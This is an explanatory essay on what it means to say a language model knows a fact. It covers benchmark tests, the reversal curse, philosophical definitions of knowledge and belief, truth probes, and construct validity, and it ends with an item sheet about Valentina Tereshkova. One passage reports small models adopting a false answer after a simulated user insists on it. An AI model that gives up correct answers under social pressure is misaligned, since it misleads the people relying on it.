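# What It Would Mean for a Language Model to Know a Fact

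## What is claimed when a model is said to know a fact

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on one. People who build and study these models routinely say that a model knows the capital of France, or that it knows more medicine than last year's version. The claim that a particular model knows a particular fact is a knowledge attribution, and people usually base one on a single right answer.

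A correct answer on a benchmark (a fixed list of questions with an answer key) can mislead readers about what a model knows. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise when given her name and asked for her son. It failed in the same way on most of the other celebrity parents tested. An ordinary benchmark might include only the question about the mother. GPT-4 would then earn the point, which would count toward a total that readers treat as a measure of its knowledge.

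### How facts get into a model and out again

Training starts from a very large body of text. The model takes a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every possible token, which is a word or a piece of one). A training algorithm then changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the word which actually followed becomes a little more probable. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these steps,

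$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

and training pushes that product up for the text in the collection. Some older models, BERT among them, learned instead to fill in a hidden word with the text on both sides in view.

Training on text sets a language model's weights; nobody enters facts directly. In pre-training, the long first phase, the model processes many sentences about Paris and France, and its weights change so that "Paris" becomes a probable continuation of "The capital of France is". Pre-training does not check whether the continuation is true because, as Berglund and colleagues remark, models learn to predict what people would write. It also does not guarantee that the model retains a given fact. Developers usually then add fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples such as questions with good answers, which changes the weights again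 and shapes how the model responds.

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The user's input goes into the context window, the text the model can take into account as it writes. A fact in an answer can come from either place. If the prompt includes an article on Valentina Tereshkova, the model can read there that she was the first woman in space. If the prompt only asks who the first woman in space was, the name has to come from the weights. Knowledge that comes from the weights is called parametric. Berglund and colleagues report that a model like GPT-4 has no trouble inferring "B is A" from "A is B" when the statement is in its context window, but that models they had fine-tuned on such statements could not do this from the weights.

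At each step, the network assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, so it should give the same answer every time. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. An evaluator who samples must therefore decide how many right answers count as a pass. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) take eight answers to each question and require more than half of the answers they can grade to be correct.

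Many recent models write intermediate steps, called thinking, before the final answer, because the prompt tells them to or because their developers trained them to. Thinking can help a model state a fact that it fails to give immediately. It can also let the model work out the answer from other facts, which is different from recalling it, so it matters whether an evaluator had thinking switched on.

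Researchers mostly write facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris) or (Dante, born in, Florence). A direct question gives the subject and asks for the object, while a reverse question gives the object and asks for the subject. GPT-4 correctly answered who Tom Cruise's mother is, but failed when given her name and asked for her son. Because a relation can be too complex for a single label, Calderon and colleagues treat each fact as a whole proposition. They take their facts from Wikipedia passages and include items such as the club where Oasis played their first gig.

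### The one-answer test

Evaluators usually test such a fact with a single item. They turn the triple into a short question or a sentence with a gap, have the model answer or complete it, and compare the result with the correct answer. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) traces the fill-in-the-blank version, or cloze test, to Taylor in 1953.

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, define a model as knowing a fact if it can predict the hidden object in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact. To test this, they built LAMA, a collection of facts about people, places and everyday things. For each relation in the encyclopedic part of the collection, they wrote one template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]". They filled in the subject, hid the object, and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate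 words for the gap. For their main score, a fact counted only when the right word ranked first.

Under that rule, a tiny difference in probability can decide whether a model counts as knowing a fact. When asked to fill in the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large, the strongest model tested, ranked Rome above Florence, though their probabilities were equal at the precision the paper reports. The right answer is Florence, so the model got no credit, but a tiny shift in its weights would have reversed the result.

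The definition makes more sense given that Petroni and colleagues were comparing language models with knowledge bases, which are databases that store triples. In a database, one query per relation is enough because the row is either there or missing. They used this analogy to defend their handwritten templates, arguing that a knowledge base would score zero if a user typed a label for a relation other than its own, and nobody counts that as a flaw. They accepted that other templates did better or worse for some relations, and concluded that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a model knows.

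A LAMA score is a lower bound only if every right answer counts as knowledge, and Petroni and colleagues' own results give some reason to doubt that. BERT-large ranked the right word first for 32.3 percent of the 34,039 facts that came from Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, but a baseline that only ranked the most common objects for each relation got 22.0 percent. Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT might have learned which names tend to occur together without having "understood" the sentences that state the facts. A LAMA score can therefore overstate or understate what a model knows. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* lists early follow-up experiments in which BERT's accuracy fell steeply when the prompt included an added irrelevant statement or negation.

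Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used questions instead of fill-in-the-blank prompts and named the task closed-book question answering. As in a closed-book exam, the model can't look anything up and has to answer from what it stored in training. They took T5, a Google model that had learned by filling in missing stretches of text, fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs, and then gave it new questions with no documents attached. It answered by greedy decoding, and on most of the tests an answer counted as correct if it matched the key, ignoring capitalization, articles and punctuation. They wanted to find out whether bigger models store more, and the scores suggested that they do. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 29.1 percent for a version with 220 million weights to 50.1 percent for one with 11 billion.

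Roberts and colleagues also checked the marking. Of 150 answers that the automatic procedure had rejected, 20 differed from the key only in phrasing, and another 20 were valid answers that the key lacked. For example, when asked where the United States launches space shuttles from, T5 named a launch pad at Kennedy, but the key had only "florida". A further 17 questions could not be answered without knowing the date or the article behind them. After correcting for all this, they put the model's accuracy at 57.8 percent, whereas automatic marking had given none of their models more than 36.2 percent on the same dataset.

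Later work often treated the closed-book score as a measure of what the weights store. *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers* (2022) reasons that a model without outside resources can do well only if it has stored the facts in its parameters. That is plausible for a long test, guessing aside, but it does not carry over to any single fact, because the model may get one answer right by luck or by a sensible guess based on the type of answer the question calls for. A model may also fail a question even though it has stored the answer.

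By 2024 the one-answer rule had reached the survey literature. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, write it as a formula. Take a record of some piece of knowledge $k$, remove the key information, and give the rest to the model $\mathcal{F}$. If its output $t$ belongs to the set $\mathbf{T}$ of correct answers, then $\mathcal{F}$ masters $k$:

$$(t \in \mathbf{T}) \Rightarrow (\mathcal{F} \text{ masters knowledge } k).$$

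The set $\mathbf{T}$ allows for more than one correct answer. In Wang and colleagues' example, a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2024, both "Biden" and "Joe Biden" are correct. The prompt can also vary (it may be a sentence, a question, or even a picture), but the formula requires success on only one version. Elsewhere in the survey, they call the knowledge that models have learned fragile, which is odd if the models have mastered it.

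### What the word leads a listener to expect

The one-answer test samples only one behaviour, but saying that someone knows a fact predicts several. If we are told that a child knows Paris is the capital of France, we expect the child to cope with the question in other words, give the same answer at home and at school, name France when someone mentions Paris as a capital, and put the fact to use. Each of these expectations links the claim of knowledge to behaviour that can be observed. These four have been tested enough in language models to discuss in turn.

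The most modest addition to LAMA's definition is to require a correct answer when the sentence is reworded. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. LAMA's definition requires only one correct completion, so this model would still count as knowing the capital.

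A change of setting keeps the fact the same but alters the language of the question, the answer format, the preceding text or the conversation so far. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show a model that correctly names Nickelodeon as the network for the television series *Zoey 101* but switches to MTV after such a change. Changes in the conversation can have a larger effect. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) kept only facts that a model got right in two different wordings, then had a simulated user insist on a false answer for up to four turns. The smallest models adopted the false answer nearly every time. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights did so for 300 of 313 facts, while Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion did so for 159 of 287. A model can evidently answer correctly when the question is reworded but fail when the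 setting changes, although giving way to a pushy user doesn't obviously mean that the model doesn't know the fact.

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son. LAMA could hardly have caught this kind of failure, since Petroni and colleagues hid only the object of each fact. LAMA tested a subject only where the collection also included the reverse relation.

The last relation is inference. A model that knows that Paris is the capital of France, and that the Louvre is in Paris, should be able to infer that the Louvre is in the French capital. Deciding what else should follow takes judgement. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami, but a strict reader could object that a footballer need not live in the city where he plays.

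Some researchers have begun to include these expectations in the definition itself. *KScope* (2025) sorts a model's knowledge by consistency as well as correctness, with a separate label, "conflicting correct knowledge", for a model that sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes a wrong one. Calderon and colleagues are stricter and count a fact as known only if the model correctly answers all four questions about it, two direct and two reverse, each phrased differently. By their rule GPT-4 did not know who Tom Cruise's mother was, though by LAMA's rule it did. Further experiments on GPT-4 could not settle which rule is right, because both sides would agree about what it answered.

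### Who has to make the judgement

How developers should spend money on improving a model depends partly on why it gets questions wrong. The fact may be missing from the weights, in which case a bigger model or more training text might help. Or the fact may be encoded, meaning that the model can reproduce it in at least one favourable context, such as the passage it probably learned it from, but fails to produce it on demand. In that case, Calderon and colleagues recommend work on the later stages of training. They found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the 2,150 facts they tested, but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without thinking. A plain accuracy score does not distinguish missing facts from encoded facts that the model fails to recall.

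Anyone who changes a model's weights to update a fact, such as which club a footballer plays for, has to establish what the model knew before and whether the edit worked. Fierro and colleagues noticed that editing studies usually apply different standards to these two questions. The studies accept one correct prediction as proof that the model knew the old fact, but require the model to give the new fact even when the prompt is paraphrased. Removing a fact altogether, perhaps because it is private, is harder. Roberts and colleagues had no way to remove a chosen fact from a trained model, and a single failure to answer is poor evidence that the fact is gone.

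Fierro and colleagues observe that we lose trust in others who seem not to know basic facts, and right answers presumably build users' trust in a model in much the same way. But users do not phrase their questions like a benchmark, and they often ask about a fact in the reverse direction. GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but a genealogist who had only her name would have got little help from it.

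## Deciding what "know" will mean

Two rules can disagree about the same answers from the same model, so a tester has to choose a definition of knowledge before running any test. Philosophers have long faced the same choice about people. In the *Theaetetus*, Plato considers and rejects the idea that knowledge is simply true judgement, and epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has since produced many rival definitions. Fierro and colleagues rewrote five of the best known so that a tester could apply them to a language model.

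### Five definitions from epistemology

Most of the five definitions rely on belief, so Fierro and colleagues first had to define belief for a model. By their definition, a model believes a statement if it has high confidence in it compared with the alternatives. The comparison matters because most models would assign a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. To believe that Berlin is the capital of Germany, a model has to be more confident in Berlin than in Hamburg or any other candidate.

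Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is nothing more than true belief. This sounds lax, but Sartwell has a demanding idea of belief. Beliefs come in systems, he argues, and nobody can believe Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes) while having no related beliefs at all. Fierro and colleagues turn this into a formal condition that they call belief⁺. If $B(p)$ stands for "the model believes $p$", then

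$$B^{+}(p)\iff B(p)\;\wedge\;\forall q\,\big[(p\Rightarrow q)\rightarrow B(q)\big]\;\wedge\;\neg\exists q\,\big[B(q)\wedge(q\Rightarrow\neg p)\big].$$

A model believes⁺ $p$ if it believes $p$, believes everything that follows from $p$, and believes nothing that contradicts $p$. Philosophers call the second condition closure. A model knows $p$ in Sartwell's sense if $p$ is true and the model believes⁺ it.

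Robert Nozick, as Fierro and colleagues present him, requires less of belief but adds justification. Mary knows that there are five oranges on the table because there are five and she counted them. For a model, they consider an answer justified if the model, or someone examining it, can give a rationale for it. Linda Zagzebski requires that the belief come from intellectual virtue, which means that the believer reached the truth because they were aiming at it. Both justification and intellectual virtue should rule out lucky guesses.

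Timothy Williamson holds that knowledge is the basic notion and that belief has to be explained in terms of it. Fierro and colleagues translate this as the claim that a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank". This is their least convincing translation. If the bank is the whole model, then by their definition the model knows anything it outputs, true or not. If the bank is a special part of the network, someone has to find that part, and Fierro and colleagues were not aware that anyone had.

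In the last definition, from J. L. Austin, knowing something means having a belief that leads to correct and relevant predictions. Fierro and colleagues write it as a looser version of belief⁺, in which the model only has to believe the relevant consequences of $p$, and only with high probability. They suggest 0.95 as a possible threshold.

### What researchers prefer

Fierro and colleagues then asked people in both fields what they thought of these definitions. They recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts and received 105 replies, about 53 from philosophers and 38 from computer scientists. The respondents read an invented story in which forensic and DNA analysis shows that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated one statement for each definition from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely).

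The two groups differed most clearly on true belief, which 49 percent of philosophers disagreed with and 52 percent of computer scientists agreed with. Intellectual virtue was the most popular definition among philosophers, with 62 percent agreeing, as did 57 percent of computer scientists. Justification also had the support of 57 percent of computer scientists, but only 47 percent of philosophers. Most computer scientists and 84 percent of philosophers disagreed with the knowledge bank definition. Austin's definition was rejected by 60 percent of philosophers, while computer scientists were divided, with 36 percent against and 31 percent in favour.

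These figures are weaker evidence about the formal definitions than they seem. To keep the survey short, Fierro and colleagues did not explain closure, so philosophers who rejected "true belief" may have been rejecting a much weaker idea than belief⁺. The survey described Austin's definition using the word "useful", which may have led some respondents to think that all knowledge has to serve a practical goal.

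The survey also asked whether language models have knowledge now. Among philosophers, 54 percent said no and 11 percent said yes. Computer scientists split 31 to 34 percent, a gap of about one person. Both groups were more open to models knowing things in theory, which 24 percent of philosophers and 55 percent of computer scientists thought possible. Both were divided on whether one definition should cover humans and nonhumans. Among computer scientists, 44 percent wanted different definitions and 34 percent wanted the same one, while philosophers were almost evenly split. A tester who wants a single definition for both has to check that people can meet it.

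### Does Llama-3 know that platypuses are mammals?

Fierro and colleagues tried out their definitions on one example. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small chat model from Meta, a few questions to find out whether it knew that platypuses are mammals. It answered that they are, and that they have soft, woolly fur, as expected of mammals. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do.

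Fierro and colleagues combined the last two answers into the statement that platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not. This implies that platypuses are not mammals, so Llama-3 appears to believe something that contradicts $p$. They concluded that, in Sartwell's sense, it does not know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this in Nozick's sense, because it gave a sound step-by-step explanation when asked. They also counted it as knowing in Austin's sense, because mammals do not lay eggs *most* of the time.

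That last concession undermines the verdict on Sartwell's definition. "Mammals do not lay eggs" can mean that no mammal does:

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{mammal}(x)\rightarrow\neg\text{lays eggs}(x)\big).$$

On this reading, an egg-laying platypus cannot be a mammal. But people usually mean such statements as generalisations that allow exceptions. "Dogs have four legs" is true even though some dogs have three. If Llama-3's "no" was a generalisation of this kind, its answers are consistent.

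Llama-3's explanation supports the generous reading. It wrote that platypuses lay eggs instead of giving birth "like most other mammals", and it described monotremes, the group that includes platypuses, as mammals that lay eggs. But when asked what a mammal is, it listed live birth among the key characteristics, which is some evidence against that reading. A better question would have been whether *any* mammal lays eggs. If Llama-3 had answered no and still described platypuses as egg-laying mammals, its answers would have contradicted each other.

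Another problem is that Fierro and colleagues built the contradiction from two separate answers and assumed that the model believed them jointly. People do not always believe the combination of things they believe one at a time. A careful historian may believe every sentence in her book and also believe, from experience, that it contains a mistake. Joining two short answers about platypuses is much safer than joining thousands of sentences, but the belief⁺ condition does not specify how many can be joined. Fierro and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one proposition for each part of the condition, and that a real test would need a large sample.

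### Why closure asks too much of people

A larger sample would not fix the full condition, because every statement has infinitely many consequences. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" implies that Paris is the capital of France or of Peru, and that Paris is the capital of France or of Peru or of Chad. Most of these are too dull for anyone to have considered, and some other consequences are too difficult. In standard logic a statement implies every logical truth, because a logical truth cannot be false. So a person who believed⁺ that Paris is the capital of France would also have to believe every logical truth, including those too long to read in a lifetime. Anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would already believe every theorem that follows from them.

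Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. No human knows anything by this standard, so when a model fails to meet it, we learn nothing about how the model differs from us. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) makes the related point that people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent, but are coherent enough for it to be useful to talk about beliefs.

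In practice a tester will check a sample of consequences and accept some failures, which amounts to adopting Austin's definition. The tester must then decide which consequences are relevant. Fierro and colleagues suggest that these might be the ones that matter for knowing $p$, or the ones that matter for some task. The choice can change the result. Whether platypuses produce milk seems relevant on any account to whether they are mammals, but the fact that they are venomous might matter only to someone building an assistant for zookeepers. The threshold matters too, since a model that got 19 of 20 relevant consequences right would score exactly 0.95 and fail, because Fierro and colleagues require *more than* 0.95.

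### Belief as a pattern that can be partly present

All of the definitions so far give a yes-or-no answer. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that belief often does not work that way. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he holds that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions, or tendencies to act and react. A person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair. These tendencies hold only when other things are equal, so the same person might keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings. Schwitzgebel compares belief to a personality trait. An extravert is someone who tends to behave, feel and think as extraverts do, whatever is going on in their brain.

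If belief is a pattern, a person can have part of it and lack the rest. *In-Between Believing* (Schwitzgebel, 2001) argues that in many cases it is not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that they don't. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, also by Schwitzgebel, discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they thought otherwise. Forgetting produces milder cases. Over the years a person might lose the ability to recall an old neighbour's name, and later the ability to recognise it, and there may be no particular day on which they stopped knowing it. GPT-4's one-way grasp of Tom Cruise's family fits the description of in-between belief quite well.

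Schwitzgebel thinks that full belief includes conscious experiences, such as revulsion at the dungarees. Since nobody has a settled way to tell whether an AI system is conscious, he proposes another term, belief\*, which leaves experience out. A language model might believe\* that Paris is the capital of France if it would consistently say so, or something equivalent, when asked directly, and would often say so when the fact was relevant to something else it was writing. For example, if a user asked about a conclusion that the fact supported, the answer should mention the fact.

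The dispositional view is close to what a tester can observe, but it doesn't set numerical thresholds for "consistently" and "frequently". A tester could also easily call almost every model an in-between believer of almost every fact, which would be of very little use to a developer. The view becomes informative when the tester reports which dispositions the model has, for example that it names the right capital however the question is worded but fails when given the capital and asked for the country.

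Other versions of the view require more. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker, who held that to believe $P$ is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if $P$ and your other beliefs were true. This fits a person who takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, but it is much less clear what a question-answering model wants. *AI Wellbeing* discusses language agents, systems that use a language model to pursue goals, and finds that nearly all the theories of belief it considers would allow such systems to have beliefs.

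### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Schwitzgebel calls his view superficial because it ignores whatever produces the pattern. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, contrasts it with "deep" accounts, on which having a belief means having some internal feature that causes the behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein favour an internal account for language models. They doubt that researchers can find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone. An economist can learn what a person believes by offering bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings and might not care about them. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain.

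They are looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way the model marks a sentence as true or false and then uses that mark in generating text. One method uses a probe, a small separate program that takes in part of the model's internal state while it processes a sentence and predicts from that state alone whether the sentence is true. A probe can always find some pattern, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether it has found anything like a belief.

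**Accuracy.** The probe's readings should mostly be true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. This rules out contested questions, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. Accuracy alone can be misleading. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even after they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently picked up something that merely correlated with truth in the original data.

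**Coherence** means that the probe's reading should stay the same when a sentence is reworded and should be logically consistent across sentences. If a model believes that Paris is in France and that Proust was a French author, the probe should also report belief in the two together. Herrmann and Levinstein accept approximate coherence, which avoids the problem with closure. But coherence alone is too weak, because a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

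**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading a model should work for cities, numbers and people, so that researchers can apply it to subjects where they do not already know the answer. The early evidence was discouraging. Marks and Tegmark found cases in which the direction inside a model that separated true from false statements differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

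**Use.** The model should rely on the representation, which a researcher can test by changing the representation. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If the researcher edits its internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model starts to recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the representation. But we do not know in general how a model would use a belief, since true beliefs are as useful for deception as for honesty.

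Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four criteria as matters of degree. The criteria apply to a method of reading beliefs, and a tester has to establish them over many sentences before the reading for any single fact means much. Even then, the probe gives evidence only of belief. Knowledge also requires that the fact be true, and perhaps that the model show some of the behaviour the earlier definitions require.

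### The case that models know nothing

Some writers think the whole exercise is a mistake. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, considers a model that continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". He says we have really asked the model which words are likely to come next in human text. It continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" in the same way, although "twinkle twinkle little star" states no fact that anyone could know. We might allow that the model knows which words tend to follow which others, but this is different from knowing that Armstrong walked on the Moon.

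The fact that models are trained to predict words is not, by itself, a strong argument against their knowing facts. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a system's training goal does not determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and we came to track the truth about at least some things because that helped us reproduce. A model might likewise come to represent what is true because doing so helps it predict text.

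Shanahan's better argument is that nothing can have beliefs about the world unless it can update them in light of evidence from the world. If Bob says Burundi is south of Rwanda, he can look at a map, ask a geographer, or lose an argument and change his mind. A language model by itself has no access to anything outside its text against which its words could turn out right or wrong. Goddu, Noë and Thompson go further in *LLMs don't know anything*. They write that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic; the knowledge belongs to the people who use these tools to find their way and calculate. They say the same of language models, which perform our tasks and have none of their own. On this argument, even a model that answered every question correctly, in every wording and in reverse, would be a tool without knowledge.

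Shanahan's position is more moderate than it has sometimes been taken to be. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that his point was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, not about what models ultimately are. He thinks the word becomes more appropriate as systems gain the ability to take in images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot. Closed-book question answering allows none of these, so it tests a model under the conditions in which Shanahan is most reluctant to speak of belief. He is still happy to say that a model "encodes" or "stores" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

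A tester can accept Goddu and colleagues' argument and still test the model. Someone who looks up Burundi in an encyclopedia has to reword the entry, turn it around and draw conclusions from it. A language model has to do that work itself, and it can fail. A test can show whether a model that names Burundi as the country south of Rwanda will also name Rwanda as the country north of Burundi. Goddu and colleagues' argument doesn't predict the result, but people who say that the model knows the fact predict that it will name Rwanda, and they can be wrong. If they are right, someone who dislikes the word "know" can describe the same pattern in other words, and a developer who needs to rely on the model is no worse off. *Six misconceptions about large language models* similarly recommends asking which tasks a model can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind.

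Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind. They asked models about 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For every case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then assumed that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision on prompt $j$, they assumed that

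$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The values of $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ set how strong a belief the model needs before it says yes to that prompt, and how sharply its answers change around that point.

Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ for a new case from the model's probability answers and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also estimated $z$ from the decisions to predict the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80 and 95 percent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. So it was useful to treat the strong models as having beliefs, and much less useful for the weak ones. A sceptic could have predicted neither result from the fact that both kinds of model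 predict words. The study also weakens Herrmann and Levinstein's reason for looking inside the model, since Smolin and Wilder recovered something stable from outputs alone. But their cases involved uncertain judgements about material in the prompt. A model could be very consistent about whether a patient needs a test and still fail to recall a fact about a capital city when the question is reversed.

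### What each choice commits a tester to measure

| If "knows" means | The tester has to measure |
|---|---|
| True belief with closure (Sartwell) | Confidence in the fact, in a large sample of what follows from it, and in statements that would contradict it. No sample can establish the full condition. |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | Confidence in the fact, and either training text that clearly states it or a chain of reasoning whose steps somebody has checked. |
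| Presence in a knowledge bank (Williamson, as adapted) | The contents of a component that someone would first have to find. Fierro and colleagues advise against using this definition. |
| Belief from intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | Which text the answer came from, and whether the model can tell reliable text from unreliable text, perhaps with a probe. |
| Belief that predicts well (Austin) | The share of relevant consequences that the model gets right, against a threshold. |
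| A pattern of dispositions (Schwitzgebel) | How often the model gives the fact in each kind of situation, with a separate result for each. |
| A belief-like internal state (Herrmann and Levinstein) | A probe's accuracy, coherence and uniformity over many sentences, and what happens to the model's answers after someone edits the state. |
| Nothing, because models cannot know (Goddu and colleagues) | No test bears on the claim. A tester can still measure the behaviour and call it something else. |

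Someone who can only send questions to a commercial model can't apply several of these definitions. Tracing an answer to its source requires the training data, and a probe requires access to the model's internal states. That leaves mainly Austin's definition and Schwitzgebel's, which need only questions and answers. Fierro and colleagues consider Austin's the closest to current practice in the field, although most of the philosophers they surveyed rejected it.

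Both leave the choice of questions to the tester, who should therefore write the list before seeing any answers. A tester who wanted to show that Llama-3 knew that platypuses are mammals could have asked only about fur, and one who wanted to show the opposite could have asked only about eggs.

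## Writing down what knowing one fact predicts

Psychologists have long written lists like this for attributes they cannot observe directly. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association was deciding what researchers should establish about a test before publishing it. A spelling test was fairly easy to justify, because its author could show that the words were a fair sample of those pupils should be able to spell. An anxiety test was harder to justify, because no single behaviour settles whether someone is anxious. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), committee members Cronbach and Meehl proposed a solution that also suits knowledge of a fact.

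They call an attribute like anxiety a construct, and they spell out its meaning in statements of one form. People who have the attribute will, in situation $X$, act in manner $Y$, with some stated probability $p$:

$$\Pr(Y \mid \text{attribute},\,X)=p.$$

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, students with high scores should also seem tense to their fraternity brothers and think less well after an electric shock. If it measures ambition, scores should vary with social class and career aims. If a researcher finds the first set of correlations but not the second, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute its users say it measures. Cronbach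 and Meehl think researchers have to argue for it piece by piece, because a single number can rarely express it.

The whole set of statements is called a nomological network, from a Greek word that Trochim, in *The Nomological Network*, translates as "lawful". Some statements link the attribute to behaviour, and others link it to other attributes. Researchers have to publish their networks because two people can use the same word for different ones. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. Similarly, people can disagree about whether GPT-4 knew who Tom Cruise's mother was because they mean different things by "know".

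The most useful statements for a tester are observable relations, which link the claim that a model knows a fact to some behaviour the claim predicts. One right answer fits the claim that the model knows the fact, but it also fits several other explanations.

### Networks for benchmarks

People who build benchmarks often write the questions first and then give the total score a name such as "reasoning". In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that they should start with a nomological network, because otherwise they may leave out whole parts of the attribute. For reasoning, researchers would write down which narrow tasks it consists of and which other abilities should correlate with it. They would then build a benchmark for each task, check whether the scores of many models correlate as expected, and try to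 resolve any conflicts.

Freiesleben considers two other accounts of validity. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too much to claim about reasoning in a language model, because it is unclear what having the attribute would involve beyond behaving in certain ways. On Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, validity depends on whether evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score. This account requires no claim about what exists inside the model, but it gives researchers little help in deciding what the attribute is, which is still in dispute for model capabilities.

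Freiesleben's predictions about reasoning are correlations across many models, whereas testing one fact in one model gives only a few passes and failures. The tester therefore has to use many other facts to find out whether the predicted relations generally hold. The causal account is also more plausible for a fact than for reasoning. Freiesleben accepts that researchers have found mechanisms inside models for some narrow behaviours, including some involving places such as Paris. If each fact were stored in one place in the weights, a tester could look there instead of asking the model questions.

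Psychologists have mostly not followed the advice. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few use networks to measure validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Freiesleben points out that it is easier to give a model more questions than to put the same people through many different tests. A tester can also start a new conversation for each question, so that one does not give away the answer to the next.

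### An item sheet for one fact

Berglund and colleagues illustrate their finding about reversed questions with the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". Tereshkova is the subject of the sentence, so the reverse question is "Who was the first woman to travel to space?", the form a quiz would use.

| Relation | Item | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What was Valentina Tereshkova the first woman to do? | Travel to space |
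| Reverse question | Who was the first woman to travel to space? | Valentina Tereshkova |
| Rewording | Which woman flew in space before any other woman had? | Valentina Tereshkova |
| Rewording | Name the woman who made the earliest spaceflight by a woman. | Valentina Tereshkova |
| Setting | The reverse question in Russian, or after a long conversation about cookery | Valentina Tereshkova |
| Inference | Had any woman flown in space before 1970? | Yes |
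| Inference with the opposite answer | Had any woman flown in space before 1962? | No |
| Fact that the inference needs | In what year did Valentina Tereshkova travel to space? | 1963 |
| Statement to accept | True or false: Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space. | True |
| Denial to reject | True or false: Valentina Tereshkova was not the first woman to travel to space. | False |
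| Near-miss control | Who was the first woman to walk in space? | Svetlana Savitskaya |

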